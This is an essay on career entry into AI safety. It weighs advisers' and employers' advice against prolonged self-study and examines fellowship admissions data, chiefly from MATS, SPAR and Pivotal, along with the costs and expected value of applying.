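# Applying to AI safety roles before you feel ready: the case against long self-study

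## What advisers, mentors and employers say

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing severe harm, whether because the systems pursue goals nobody meant to give them or because people misuse them. In 2022, only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce the gravest of these risks, according to *AI safety technical research*, a career review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The field has grown a good deal since then, but it still has no fixed entry path like the one in medicine, so newcomers must decide for themselves how long to prepare before applying. Many try to study alone first. Career advisers, research mentors and some employers in the field advise them not to do this for long, and instead to learn the basics quickly and then apply, early and often, to programs and jobs.

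Empirical AI safety researchers run experiments on existing AI models, which takes a lot of programming. Theoretical researchers work with proofs and formal concepts, and there are fewer jobs for them. Research leads, who usually have a doctorate, choose the projects, and contributors, who are often software engineers, carry them out. Outside research, there are jobs in policy, communications and operations (hiring, finance, running an office). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that many organisations name operations as their worst shortage.

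People usually enter AI safety by taking an introductory course, then doing a small project or a bootcamp, then a fellowship, and then getting a job. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs a free 30-hour introductory course. A fellowship is a fixed-term program, often paid, in which a newcomer does a research or policy project under a mentor. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* arranges these programs in levels, with the easier fellowships before the harder ones.

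MATS, based mainly in Berkeley and London, is among the largest AI safety fellowships and the hardest to enter. MATS (2026) reports supporting more than 500 researchers since late 2021, with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other institutes. For its ten-week autumn round, it offered each fellow $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. Each fellow joins a stream, a group run by one mentor or team, which reviews and ranks its own applicants. MATS tells applicants that some streams add an interview or a work test, a timed sample of the job's tasks.

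Self-study means learning alone from courses, papers and exercises, without feedback from a mentor, employer or selection process. Nobody has set an exact limit on how long it should last, but the figures advisers use range from a couple of dozen hours for general reading to about 200 hours for technical basics. 80,000 Hours tells people to find out what a role requires before they put hundreds of hours into machine learning, and to get feedback on their plans before they spend more than about 100 hours replicating published papers. A year spent alone with textbooks is well over all of these figures.

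### The case for starting early

Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd for the podcast, directs readers to a three-month transition guide by Matt Beard, one of the organisation's advisers. Beard thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can make the transition in that time. He asks for a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day. The goal is for a newcomer to be able to talk with someone at a conference for half an hour and come across as understanding the central problems and a few proposed solutions. For most jobs, it is enough to know what a transformer is (the neural-network design behind current language models) and why it matters, without being able to build one.

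The next steps after the reading are short tests of fit, each taking a weekend or a few evenings, and then applications, including some for jobs where the applicant can't tell how competitive they would be. Beard suggests that roughly 25% of applications go to dream jobs, 50% to the core target, and the rest to safer jobs outside AI safety that teach a useful skill for a year. He has seen many people underrate themselves, and he thinks interview preparation and work tests teach something whatever the outcome.

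Beard also reports that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a newcomer needs to know what share of the people who follow the steps find work. An adviser may never learn that, since people who give up have little reason to write back. There is probably a selection effect too, as people who carry out a demanding plan were likely to do better anyway. Advisers are more reliable on the errors they see repeatedly. Beard has had people tell him that they had nothing to contribute and then take AI safety jobs a few months later, and after hundreds of calls he is well placed to say that this misjudgement is common.

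Todd gave much the same sequence in his interview. He suggested asking insiders what to do next to be in the best possible position for a given job in three months, then applying to as many things as possible. He acknowledged the competition, and said that someone who gets no offers should spend the next year or two learning a useful skill in a startup, in government or in some other cause.

Neel Nanda sets a time limit on initial study. He leads Google DeepMind's team on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. His guidance, last updated in September 2025, divides the beginner's path into three stages. In the first, the beginner spends at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, coding a small transformer and learning a handful of standard techniques. The second takes two to four weeks and consists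 of throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. In the third, the beginner works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops the project at the end of a sprint unless it looks truly promising.

Nanda argues that people can't tell which gaps in their knowledge matter until they are working on a project, and they can go back and fill those gaps then. Beginners also learn quickly to run experiments and interpret the results, because the feedback comes soon. Judging which problems deserve the effort takes far longer to learn, and comes mostly from doing research. Nanda often sees academic people spend months reading papers before they write any code. He also describes people who search so long for the best possible research topic that they never do anything.

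The 200 hours in Nanda's first stage fit into a month only for someone studying full-time. At eight hours a week, alongside a job, they take 25 weeks, and Nanda says that part-timers may take longer. Someone who follows his timetable exactly can therefore still be studying alone after half a year. His subject is also unusually well suited to a quick start, because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives results fast. He adds that his curriculum prepares people for independent research, and that most company laboratories require much stronger engineering skills, which take much longer to develop.

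Some of the bluntest advice to apply dates from 2022 and 2023, when fewer people were competing. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the field was growing by about 25%.

Marius Hobbhahn applied for AI safety jobs in 2022, reached several final rounds and got no offer. A year later he was hiring for Apollo Research, a safety organisation. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he calls his old feeling that he had to prepare a lot more "mostly false". His rule was to apply if he would take the job and expected to get through the screening interview, and he suspected that even this was too strict. He learned things in interviews that he could not have read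 anywhere, because organisations' public writing lagged three to six months behind their current work. In one late interview he could not answer detailed questions about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to aim at what people intend. He knew at once that he had lost the job, and he changed his research agenda because of it.

Writing in April 2022 for job seekers in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), Michael Aird and Akash recommend about 20 applications a year for someone looking for work and about five for someone who is not. They concede that the numbers "feel pretty made up" but stand by the procedure. They argue that people predict badly which offers they will get, so it makes more sense to apply than to deliberate, and that a recruiter who turns someone down may still recommend them elsewhere. They guess that employers would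 gladly hear from a person with a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of accepting. Even so, they think 50 applications a year is probably too many.

*When in doubt, apply*, a slightly earlier essay in the same spirit, limits its advice to people who have already decided that applying is their right next step. The author thought it would probably be better for most people, especially newcomers, to explore more slowly at first by testing projects, building skills and going to events.

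### Starting research and sending applications

These advisers, mentors and employers all think that long private reading is a mistake, but "stop studying and start doing research" and "apply now" are separate pieces of advice, and a person can follow either one without the other.

Nanda argues mainly for research. He recommends programs such as MATS and calls finding a mentor a major priority, but he wants people to have public research to show when they approach one. Aird and Akash rank applications above independent projects, reading and short courses, which they think people should do only with time left over. *Stop applying and get to work* takes nearly the opposite position. Its author put applications first for about seven months from March 2025, found it discouraging, and now tells people to begin the work without waiting for approval from a fellowship or an employer, if they can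 motivate themselves and have enough savings.

Hobbhahn holds both views, though he puts more weight on the work. His main recommendation is to get better at what the job requires and to leave evidence that others can check. He imagines two candidates for an interpretability post with similar education and equally good ideas, one of whom has also finished a three-month project and published the code. The employer knows far more about whether that candidate can do the work, enjoys it and finishes things. Three months is short compared with the five or so years of education both candidates have, but in Hobbhahn's experience the project makes a huge difference to the employer. He was also selective in his own search, settling on five or six organisations after ruling out any that he liked less than his fallback of independent research.

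Sometimes the conflict disappears because the application is itself research. Nanda's stream at MATS asks applicants for a short project of their own, and Kidd says a rejected applicant still has something to put on GitHub. An application made up of a CV and a few short answers doesn't produce anything like that, so the case for sending it depends on the chance of success and what the applicant learns from the process.

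A more crowded field does not weaken the older advice to start research early, because that advice depends on how people learn. If anything, visible work is worth more when many others are applying. The advice to send many applications may have aged less well, because it depends on the odds of success, which have changed since 2022.

### What employers ask for

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on the risks of advanced AI (*Survey results*). Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can teach someone enough about the field to get hired, if the candidate is talented or has one to three years of experience in a relevant skill. They made an exception for technical research. In policy, one to three years of general experience seemed to be plenty. The leaders also strongly emphasised public work, such as blog posts, videos and software that people can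 try.

So learning about AI safety itself can be quick, though building the underlying skills usually takes longer. Beard's estimate of three months makes most sense for someone who already writes good software, runs organisations or knows how legislation works, and only needs to learn what the field is about. A student with none of these skills needs longer, and little in the survey suggests otherwise.

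BlueDot heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers, as it reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They want people who can lead work on their own from the start and have a record to prove it, either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. The record may come from outside AI safety. BlueDot concludes that the main thing capable people lack is knowledge of the field, and recommends its own course as the remedy. It has an interest in that conclusion, though the leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed also mentioned BlueDot's courses first among the programs they recommend.

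The most detailed account comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS presents it as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It describes a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the guidance gets worse, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need little supervision. To find them, they give more weight to a reference from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or even publications.

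Nobody can earn a supervisor's reference by studying alone, and this is a stronger argument against long self-study than any in the advisers' guides. Employers who cannot spare a supervisor will turn beginners away, so it makes more sense to apply to fellowships than to every research laboratory. Fellowships include supervision, and a mentor watches the newcomer work for months. Some of the people MATS interviewed, though, found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close direction.

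AI tools are raising the standard for applicants further. The interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because juniors often accept poorly designed code that somebody later has to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. If they are right, someone who studies alone until 2028 before applying may find fewer entry-level posts.

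People disagree about how ready someone should be for the fellowships themselves. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts the programs by the stage an applicant should have reached, and puts MATS and Anthropic's fellowship in the most advanced group. Its author placed the programs with the help of an AI model and admits that the placements are debatable. MATS encourages people to apply even if they do not meet all its criteria, and says that earlier applications do not count against them. It gains from a large pool of applicants, so the invitation alone is weak evidence of how ready applicants need to be. But MATS also says in its admissions guidance that it accepts only about 4–7% of applicants, and suggests research programs, technical bootcamps and self-directed projects as ways to improve the odds.

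Kidd was franker, telling The Cognitive Revolution that many people do a moderate amount of retraining and then cannot get hired because they fall below the level hiring managers want. He said that fellows who arrive with more research experience do much better on average, and he thought many people should stay in academia and finish a degree. He was speaking shortly before an application deadline, on a podcast that MATS had sponsored, and he also urged listeners to apply and to treat the process as a learning experience. His discouraging remarks are the more credible part of the interview because they ran against his interest at the time.

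Staff at two AI labs have described tests that people can try at home. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that it would probably want to interview a research engineering applicant who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic said the same of anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both tests measure ability, so someone who passes has no reason to wait until they feel confident. However, the tests are probably too easy for the end of 2026, because AI agents can now do much of that work.

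### A job in place of more study

Some advisers tell people to wait before moving into AI safety, but hardly any recommend studying alone in the meantime. 80,000 Hours says in its career review that strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles now, and that others may need "possibly several years" to build their skills. It says the best way to become a good machine-learning engineer is to get a job as one, and that many people find independent learning fairly tough because they have much less structure and mentorship. Huon Porteous, who runs the organisation's advising team, also thinks that working as a software or machine-learning engineer improves a person's chances in safety work and gives them a solid plan B. He adds that many safety roles are hard to get even with experience. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* gives a middle figure of about a year for learning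 and job hunting together, and warns readers to make sure they can afford it.

A year in an ordinary engineering or policy job differs from a year of self-study in nearly everything that employers say they look at. An engineer has colleagues who review the code and a manager who notices when it fails, and leaves with a record that an AI safety organisation will recognise. Some things may also be learnable only on the job. MATS found that putting safety research into production at the largest AI companies takes engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry. It also found that much of what a policy worker has to know about government is tacit and does not come from reading alone.

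A doctorate is a less clear case. 80,000 Hours treats it as close to the default for people who want to lead research. But it takes four to six years, and students may work for long periods with very little supervision or feedback, which can make it close to paid self-study if the supervisor is inattentive.

People who take a job can also keep applying for others. Aird and Akash's figure of five applications a year was for people with no plan to leave their current job.

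## What admissions records show

Most AI safety programs publish at best a rough acceptance rate (offers divided by applications), so the odds of a successful application are hard to find out. Much more information is available for MATS. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis dated 10 May 2026, follows 2,203 applicants through the summer 2026 round and uses internal data from four earlier rounds.

The analysis is unsigned and sits outside MATS's website. An AI model may have produced much of it. The technical notes to *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, one of its 31 parts, mention the kind of instruction file that programmers write for Anthropic's coding agent. Several summary sentences also conflict with the tables beside them. The counts in the tables look more reliable than the prose, and they fit what MATS has announced about the round, which had staged admissions, 120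 fellows and 100 mentors.

### From application to offer

Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more of five research tracks, such as empirical work, theory or policy. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications, and these scores determined most of the places at the next stage, stream review. There, applicants chose the streams they wanted to join, and each stream ranked the people it would take.

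| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got an interview, work test or ranking | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on the waiting list. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts. It also states that about 30% of the people at stream review end up ranked, but the correct figure is 23.5% (189 of 804).

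The first screen removed only about one applicant in ten. Scoring removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. The number who reached stream review is uncertain, because *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* counts 1,059 people who submitted a list of streams and does not explain why that is higher than 804. On either count, more than half of applicants left before any stream reviewed them. Their rejections reflect a language model's reading of their applications, and they learned almost nothing about what a researcher would think of their work.

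Offer rates also differed by track. About 6.4% of the people who chose the empirical track got an offer, compared with 3.8% in policy and strategy and 2.2% in compute infrastructure. These figures are rough because people could choose several tracks, and the analysis counts an offer under every track the person chose.

### A falling acceptance rate

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By summer 2025, the rate was 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. These two ways of counting probably explain the 4–7% range in MATS's admissions guidance. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows, and *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for that round, which puts the higher figure at 6.7%.

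It is less clear whether the summer 2026 rate of 5.7% continues the decline. The MATS analysis also describes that round's applications as completed. If "completed" means the same in both years, the rate fell by a percentage point and applications rose by 52% in a year, which fits Kidd's estimate of 40% to 70%. But MATS changed its process in 2026. If the new total includes everyone who filled in the first form, the 5.7% should be compared with 4.3%, which would mean the rate rose.

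MATS gives no application numbers on its *Autumn 2026* page or in its announcement of the winter 2027 round, so summer 2026 is the latest round with a known acceptance rate.

### Returning applicants

Returning applicants to MATS do better than first-time applicants, as we would expect if people learn something useful from a first application. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that in summer 2026, streams ranked 86 of 567 returning applicants (15.2%) and 102 of 1,633 first-time applicants (6.2%). At stream review in the empirical track, they ranked 72 of 278 returning applicants (25.9%) and 75 of 513 first-time applicants (14.6%).

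The table does not support the author's conclusion that most of the gap arises at earlier stages. Returning applicants reached stream review in the empirical track 1.56 times as often as first-time applicants (278 of 567, or 49%, against 513 of 1,633, or 31%). Among those who reached review, streams ranked returning applicants 1.77 times as often. The total advantage is the product of these two ratios, so stream review contributes at least as much to it as all the earlier stages together. This calculation is approximate because the totals of 567 and 1,633 cover every track, so it assumes that both groups chose the empirical track about equally often.

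The correction matters because mentors do the judging at stream review. Returning applicants reached that stage with an average score of 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4, nearly the same as the 2.44 for other applicants, so the mentors must have been responding to something the score missed. Returning applicants may have chosen their streams better, written better answers or done more relevant research since their last attempt.

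None of this proves that a first application helps, because stronger applicants may be more likely to reapply, and that alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of every 100 applicants are strong and each have a 30% chance of making a stream's list, while the other 85 each have a 2% chance. Suppose also that half of the strong applicants and a tenth of the rest apply again, having learned nothing in the meantime. Streams would rank 6.2% of first-time applicants and about 15% of returning ones.

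Returning applicants have also had more time to improve, and someone who spent the same months on the same research without having applied before might have improved just as much. To separate these explanations, MATS would need to know when each returning applicant previously applied and how far they got. The application form had only a yes-or-no question about earlier attempts, and the author recommends recording more in future rounds.

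Returning applicants made a stream's list more than twice as often as newcomers. This supports MATS's promise not to hold earlier applications against anyone, since a heavy penalty would make such a result unlikely.

### How MATS scores applicants

In the empirical track, research skills make up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Machine-learning engineering accounts for half of the technical part, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. *Are the composite weights right?* explains that MATS set these weights by judgment. MATS also adjusts research experience for how closely it matches the streams an applicant is interested in, counting directly relevant experience in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%.

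An extra point for directly relevant research skills adds 0.5 to the total, compared with 0.175 for machine-learning engineering and about 0.1 for software engineering. An applicant with full marks for research in a distant field loses 0.8 of a point, roughly twice the average gap between returning and first-time applicants.

These weights favour people who follow Nanda's advice to do research early, and a year of coding exercises improves only the smaller parts of the score. After interviewing Kidd, the host of The Cognitive Revolution concluded that MATS effectively requires some tangible research output.

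Time spent around AI safety seems to matter little. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* uses a standard measure of how often a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher value than a randomly chosen unranked one, where chance would give 50%. The result was 52.5% for the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in. For years of involvement, it was about 60% among the 1,235 people with a usable answer. Those years may include jobs and courses as well as private study, so this is only indirect evidence about self-study.

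A short exercise in which applicants put AI risks in order of importance gave 65%. Streams ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose order was closest to a reference answer, and 3.8% of the fifth whose order was furthest from it. So understanding the field may well help, even though long involvement adds little.

It is much harder to say whether MATS selects the people who will do the best research. In three earlier rounds, applicants took a coding test made by CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the scores predicted admission fairly well, at 70% to 78% on the same measure, but did not predict how mentors later rated the fellows. The correlations with those ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

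In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the applicant yeedrag (2025) describes getting full marks on the test but no offer, and reports knowing people who got in with 480 or 500 out of 600.

Other application data predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that test results, education and reviewers' marks together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings in the three rounds. Its summary gives a figure below 25% for every round, which contradicts the last two numbers. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that in summer 2026 the new score had no visible relationship with results on a take-home test designed by Anthropic. However, only 87 people took that test, and MATS had already selected them.

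The same problem affects the mentors' ratings, because mentors rated only people who had got in, and the coding comparison covers just 57 to 71 of them per round. Someone who gets in with a weak coding result usually has another strength, which may also help during the fellowship. Coding ability can then look useless among fellows even if it would separate good from bad researchers among all applicants. The ratings do show that small differences between strong applications are a poor guide to who will do well, but they don't show that MATS chose badly.

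Streams rarely ranked applicants with very low scores, however. In the empirical track, they ranked 0.9% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, compared with 2.7%, 3.0% and 8.4% of the next three fifths and 28.7% of the highest fifth. Part of this pattern is automatic, since low scores kept many people from reaching stream review.

The pattern is much less regular among applicants who reached stream review. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* covers 575 people at that stage. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth, 30% of the third-lowest tenth and 38% of the highest, although the author writes that the bottom several tenths "essentially never get ranked".

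Some people also reached stream review by other routes. Nanda, for instance, runs his own selection process. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 14 of his trainees who had not passed the scoring stage, and 8 of them still made a stream's list, mostly through his process. The group is small, and Nanda already knew their work, but the results suggest that much of the harm from a low score comes from mentors not seeing the application.

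### Applying to several projects

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is easier to enter than MATS. It is part-time and remote, and pairs newcomers with mentors for three-month projects. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and does not require research experience. People apply to each project separately, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives autumn 2025 acceptance rates by the number of projects they chose. The MATS analysis has similar figures for streams, but they cover making a stream's list rather than getting an offer.

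| Projects or streams applied to | SPAR: accepted by any project | MATS: ranked by any stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 5.5% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 18.7% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 17.5% |
| 11–15 | – | 26.8% |
| 16–20 | – | 29.5% |
| More than 20 | – | 23.2% |

At SPAR, people who send more applications are more likely to be accepted, but each application is less likely to succeed. If the three groups sent about 1.5, 4 and 8 applications per person, then roughly 9, 5 and 4 of every 100 applications led to acceptances. If every application had the same independent chance as those from the group that sent the fewest, people sending four would have been accepted 31% of the time and people sending eight 52% of the time. The real rates are well below that. People probably apply to their best matches first, and a weakness that puts off one mentor may also put off the next.

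People who apply widely may be stronger applicants to begin with. At MATS, applicants who chose one or two streams averaged a score of 1.29, and those who chose 16 to 20 averaged 2.67. The author attributes most of the benefit of applying widely to this difference in scores. But in the statistical model that includes both score and number of streams, the number of streams has the larger coefficient (0.28, against 0.19 for the score).

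Streams ranked 5.5% of the MATS applicants who chose one or two streams and 18.7% of those who chose three to five. This is the most useful comparison because the two groups' average scores are close (1.29 and 1.37). Applicants who chose six to ten streams did no better than those who chose three to five, despite higher scores. Applying to a few well-chosen streams therefore looks much better than applying to one, but the gain from adding many more is uncertain. The groups may also differ in ways the score does not measure, so the extra applications may not account for the whole increase from 5.5% to 18.7%.

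Which projects someone chooses may matter more. SPAR's most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and its least popular received five. SPAR advises people to look for less crowded projects and ones that need skills they already have.

### One applicant's chances

Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, puts its acceptance rate at around 3% and those of similar programs at 1–5%. In *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, written for an earlier round, Pivotal points out that applicants don't all have the same chance. It suggests that people compare themselves with past fellows, and expects those with similar profiles to have a considerably better chance than average.

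In the MATS empirical track, streams ranked 8.7% of all applicants, but the rate in the highest-scoring fifth was about thirty times the rate in the lowest. Applicants don't know their scores in advance, so someone who feels unready can't tell from the average whether their own chance of being ranked is 1% or 25%.

A falling acceptance rate can overstate how much harder a program has become for a strong applicant to enter. If the lowest-scoring two fifths of MATS's empirical applicants had not applied, and streams had made the same choices among the rest, the streams would have ranked 13.4% of the pool instead of 8.7%, but no remaining applicant would have had a better chance. Some of the fall since 2022 may come from an influx of weak applications, although the published rates do not show how much.

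An acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the same person would do better by applying now or after six more months of study. That would require comparing results for similar people who applied at different points in their preparation. MATS's figures on returning applicants come closest, but they leave out everyone who waited before first applying.

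## What an application costs and what it is worth

The student who got full marks on MATS's coding test but no offer from MATS applied to seven programs for 2025–26. By the student's own count, the applications took about 63 hours. They led to three offers.

| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | One work test, no offer |
| Astra, a fellowship at the Berkeley research centre Constellation | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
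| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MARS, a mostly remote mentoring program | 4 | No offer after the second round |
| LASR Labs, a London research program | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA, a research fellowship | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI, an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI | 3 | Still waiting |

The total is less than a third of the 200 hours that Nanda allows for the first month of study. Some of it was also practice for research, since Astra gave applicants five hours to form hypotheses about a set topic, run experiments and prepare a presentation. The student saved time on the Astra application by adapting answers written for MATS and reusing the same references and coding score.

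Few newcomers should expect the same results. The student already had a first-author paper, a summer internship in AI security testing and two willing referees. People who get offers are also probably more likely to publish a log. Luck mattered too. SPAR first rejected the student from every project, and changed its decision only after two mentors expressed surprise and the student contacted the organisers.

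*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a log from early 2019, lists 20 applications for positions in effective altruism, none of which led to an offer. The applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the author guesses that searching for posts and looking into visas would roughly double that. The author had ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Four applications took more than half of the time, and three of those included long work tests or trials. Most of the positions were outside AI safety, so the hours are a poor guide to fellowships today, but they show how much time an applicant can spend getting close to an offer without receiving one.

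A log without offers may also come from an unfinished search. In *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), an anonymous applicant mostly seeking AI safety positions reported 18 rejections and no acceptances. By June 2024, the applicant had added about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

### Costs by stage

The first stage takes only part of the time a full application requires. MATS (2026) estimated one to two hours for the first form in its summer round. For winter 2027, it advised setting aside a few hours for a form with two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Only applicants who advance in the empirical track take the coding assessment, which lasts three to five hours.

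Most of the work comes later. The author of *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), who got into an OpenAI stream for autumn 2026, spent 35 to 40 hours in all:

- 2 hours on the first form
- 4 hours on tests
- 20 to 25 hours on answers for nine streams
- 10 hours preparing for an interview

The author thinks 24 hours and applications to three to five streams would have been enough. An earlier applicant recorded 31 hours in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024), but that included an unusually high twelve interviews, which led to five acceptances.

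Most MATS applicants leave before stream review, so they never have to write the long answers for individual streams. People far below the standard therefore tend to spend only a few hours applying, while those who come close spend much more. Pivotal calculated that application time matters a lot, so it cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

Aird and Akash point out in *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* that a first application form often takes 30 to 120 minutes, and that people can easily spend that long deciding whether to fill it in.

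### When an application is worth the time

In the simplest version of the decision, a person should apply if

p × V + I > c

where p is the chance of an offer, V is what the offer is worth to them, I is what they learn from the attempt and c is what the attempt costs. All but p can be in hours. If an offer is worth 100 hours to someone, they would give up 100 hours of their time to have it.

Suppose an applicant has the average 5.7% chance at MATS and learns nothing from applying. A 2-hour form is worth completing if they value an offer at more than 35 hours of their time (2 ÷ 0.057), and a 22-hour process is worth completing if they value it at more than about 386 hours.

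The first figure is too low, because nobody gets an offer from the form alone, and the second is too high, because most applicants never spend the 22 hours. Suppose the form takes 2 hours and everything from stream review onwards takes 20. If 36.5% of applicants reach stream review, as in summer 2026, the average applicant spends about 9 hours (2 + 0.365 × 20). Applying is then worth the time if an offer is worth at least about 163 hours, or four weeks of full-time work.

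People who reach stream review can decide again whether to continue. About 15.7% of people at that stage got offers, so spending another 20 hours is worthwhile if they value an offer at more than about 128 hours of their time. Anyone who values it at less can stop, having lost only the time already spent.

A student with no better summer job might easily value the MATS stipend and the start of a research career at more than four weeks of work, but an engineer who would have to leave a well-paid job might not. The applicant's chance of getting an offer matters just as much. If it is 1%, an offer has to be worth at least 200 hours of work to justify even the 2-hour form.

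### Pivotal's calculator

Pivotal does the same calculation in money. The formula in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* is

expected gain = p × (F + N − A) + I − c

Here F is the stipend of £6,000 or £8,000 plus about £1,500 in travel, accommodation and meals. N is the value of the network, the mentoring and the good the fellow might do. A is what the applicant would otherwise earn during the fellowship, I is a fixed £10 for what they learn, and c is the hours they spend applying times the value of an hour to them. Pivotal uses two invented applicants as examples. The last two rows below follow from its formula.

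| | Undergraduate | Early-career professional |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offer | 2% | 10% |
| Stipend and benefits | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Network, mentoring and impact | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Other income given up | £3,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of applying | £80 (4 hours) | £180 (3 hours) |
| Expected gain | £180 | −£20 |
| Chance needed to break even | 0.6% | 11.3% |

The undergraduate should apply despite a below-average chance, while the professional, who is five times as likely to get in, narrowly should not. Spending two hours instead of three would turn the professional's loss into a gain of £40. But if the professional valued the network, mentoring and impact at £8,000 instead of £10,000, the fellowship would be worth less than their current job, and they shouldn't apply however likely they were to get in. The answer depends heavily on this valuation, which applicants more or less have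 to guess.

A commenter on Pivotal's post raised several objections. Job seekers may already be sending as many applications as they have energy for, so each one takes the place of another application rather than free time. The chances are probably very uneven, with a few exceptional applicants likely to get in and most having almost no chance. The job an applicant would otherwise take also offers connections and impact, which the calculation should subtract. Repeated rejections are also demotivating.

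Pivotal accepted the point about the other job. It replied that the fellowship takes more than a hundred times as many hours as the application, so what someone would otherwise do in those months matters most. It also thought the formula could account for demotivation if people who find applying very unpleasant valued their time at, say, £200 an hour.

At that price, the undergraduate's gain of £180 becomes a loss of £540. The reply is therefore a bigger concession than it seems, because for some people the unpleasantness of applying determines whether it is worthwhile. A higher hourly price also can't account for harm that comes after the rejection, such as giving up on the field.

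Pivotal's formula can give a positive or negative result, but its closing advice leans towards applying. It tells people who get a negative result that feels wrong to listen to their gut and apply, and people who get a positive result but feel unsure to trust the numbers and apply. Pivotal benefits from more applications, although it does say that someone with a 1% chance, time worth £100 an hour, a very strong alternative job and doubts about working in AI safety probably shouldn't apply.

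### What an offer leads to

Much of the value of a fellowship offer lies in the jobs that may follow. Anthropic doesn't guarantee its fellows a job, but in a fellowship posting with a January 2026 deadline, it wrote that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. A spring posting gave a range of 25–50%. By autumn, after more than 200 people had taken part, Anthropic reported that over 35% of past fellows had joined it full-time. These numbers are compatible, because some people decline offers and cohorts differ.

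In January 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. It now gives 75% for those who took part before 2026. Both figures count alumni working anywhere in the field.

These percentages overstate the effect of the programs, because both select people who are already skilled and want to work in AI safety, and many of them would have found such work anyway. The fellow who joined the OpenAI stream, for example, gave up a place in a machine-learning master's program at Carnegie Mellon University. Nobody knows what share of MATS fellows would have worked in the field without the program. If 50% would have and 75% do, then MATS raised their chances by 25 percentage points.

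The first number may also be too high, because alumni choose whether to answer the program's survey and, according to the MATS analysis, engaged and successful people are more likely to do so. A fairer comparison would follow the people on the summer 2026 waiting list alongside those who got offers. Streams wanted both groups, so later differences between them would be better evidence of MATS's own effect.

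Anthropic's figure is somewhat easier to interpret. Anthropic researchers watch each fellow work for four months, and employers give that kind of evidence great weight. So the fellowship probably helps some people get hired who would not have been hired through an ordinary application, but we can't tell from the 35% how many.

### What applicants learn

An unexplained rejection is weak evidence that an applicant is unsuited to the field. Suppose an applicant thinks their chance of an offer is equally likely to be 25% or 1%. After one rejection, the probability that their chance was 25% should fall only from 50% to 43%. Even five rejections from equally selective programs would lower it only to 20%, if the decisions were independent.

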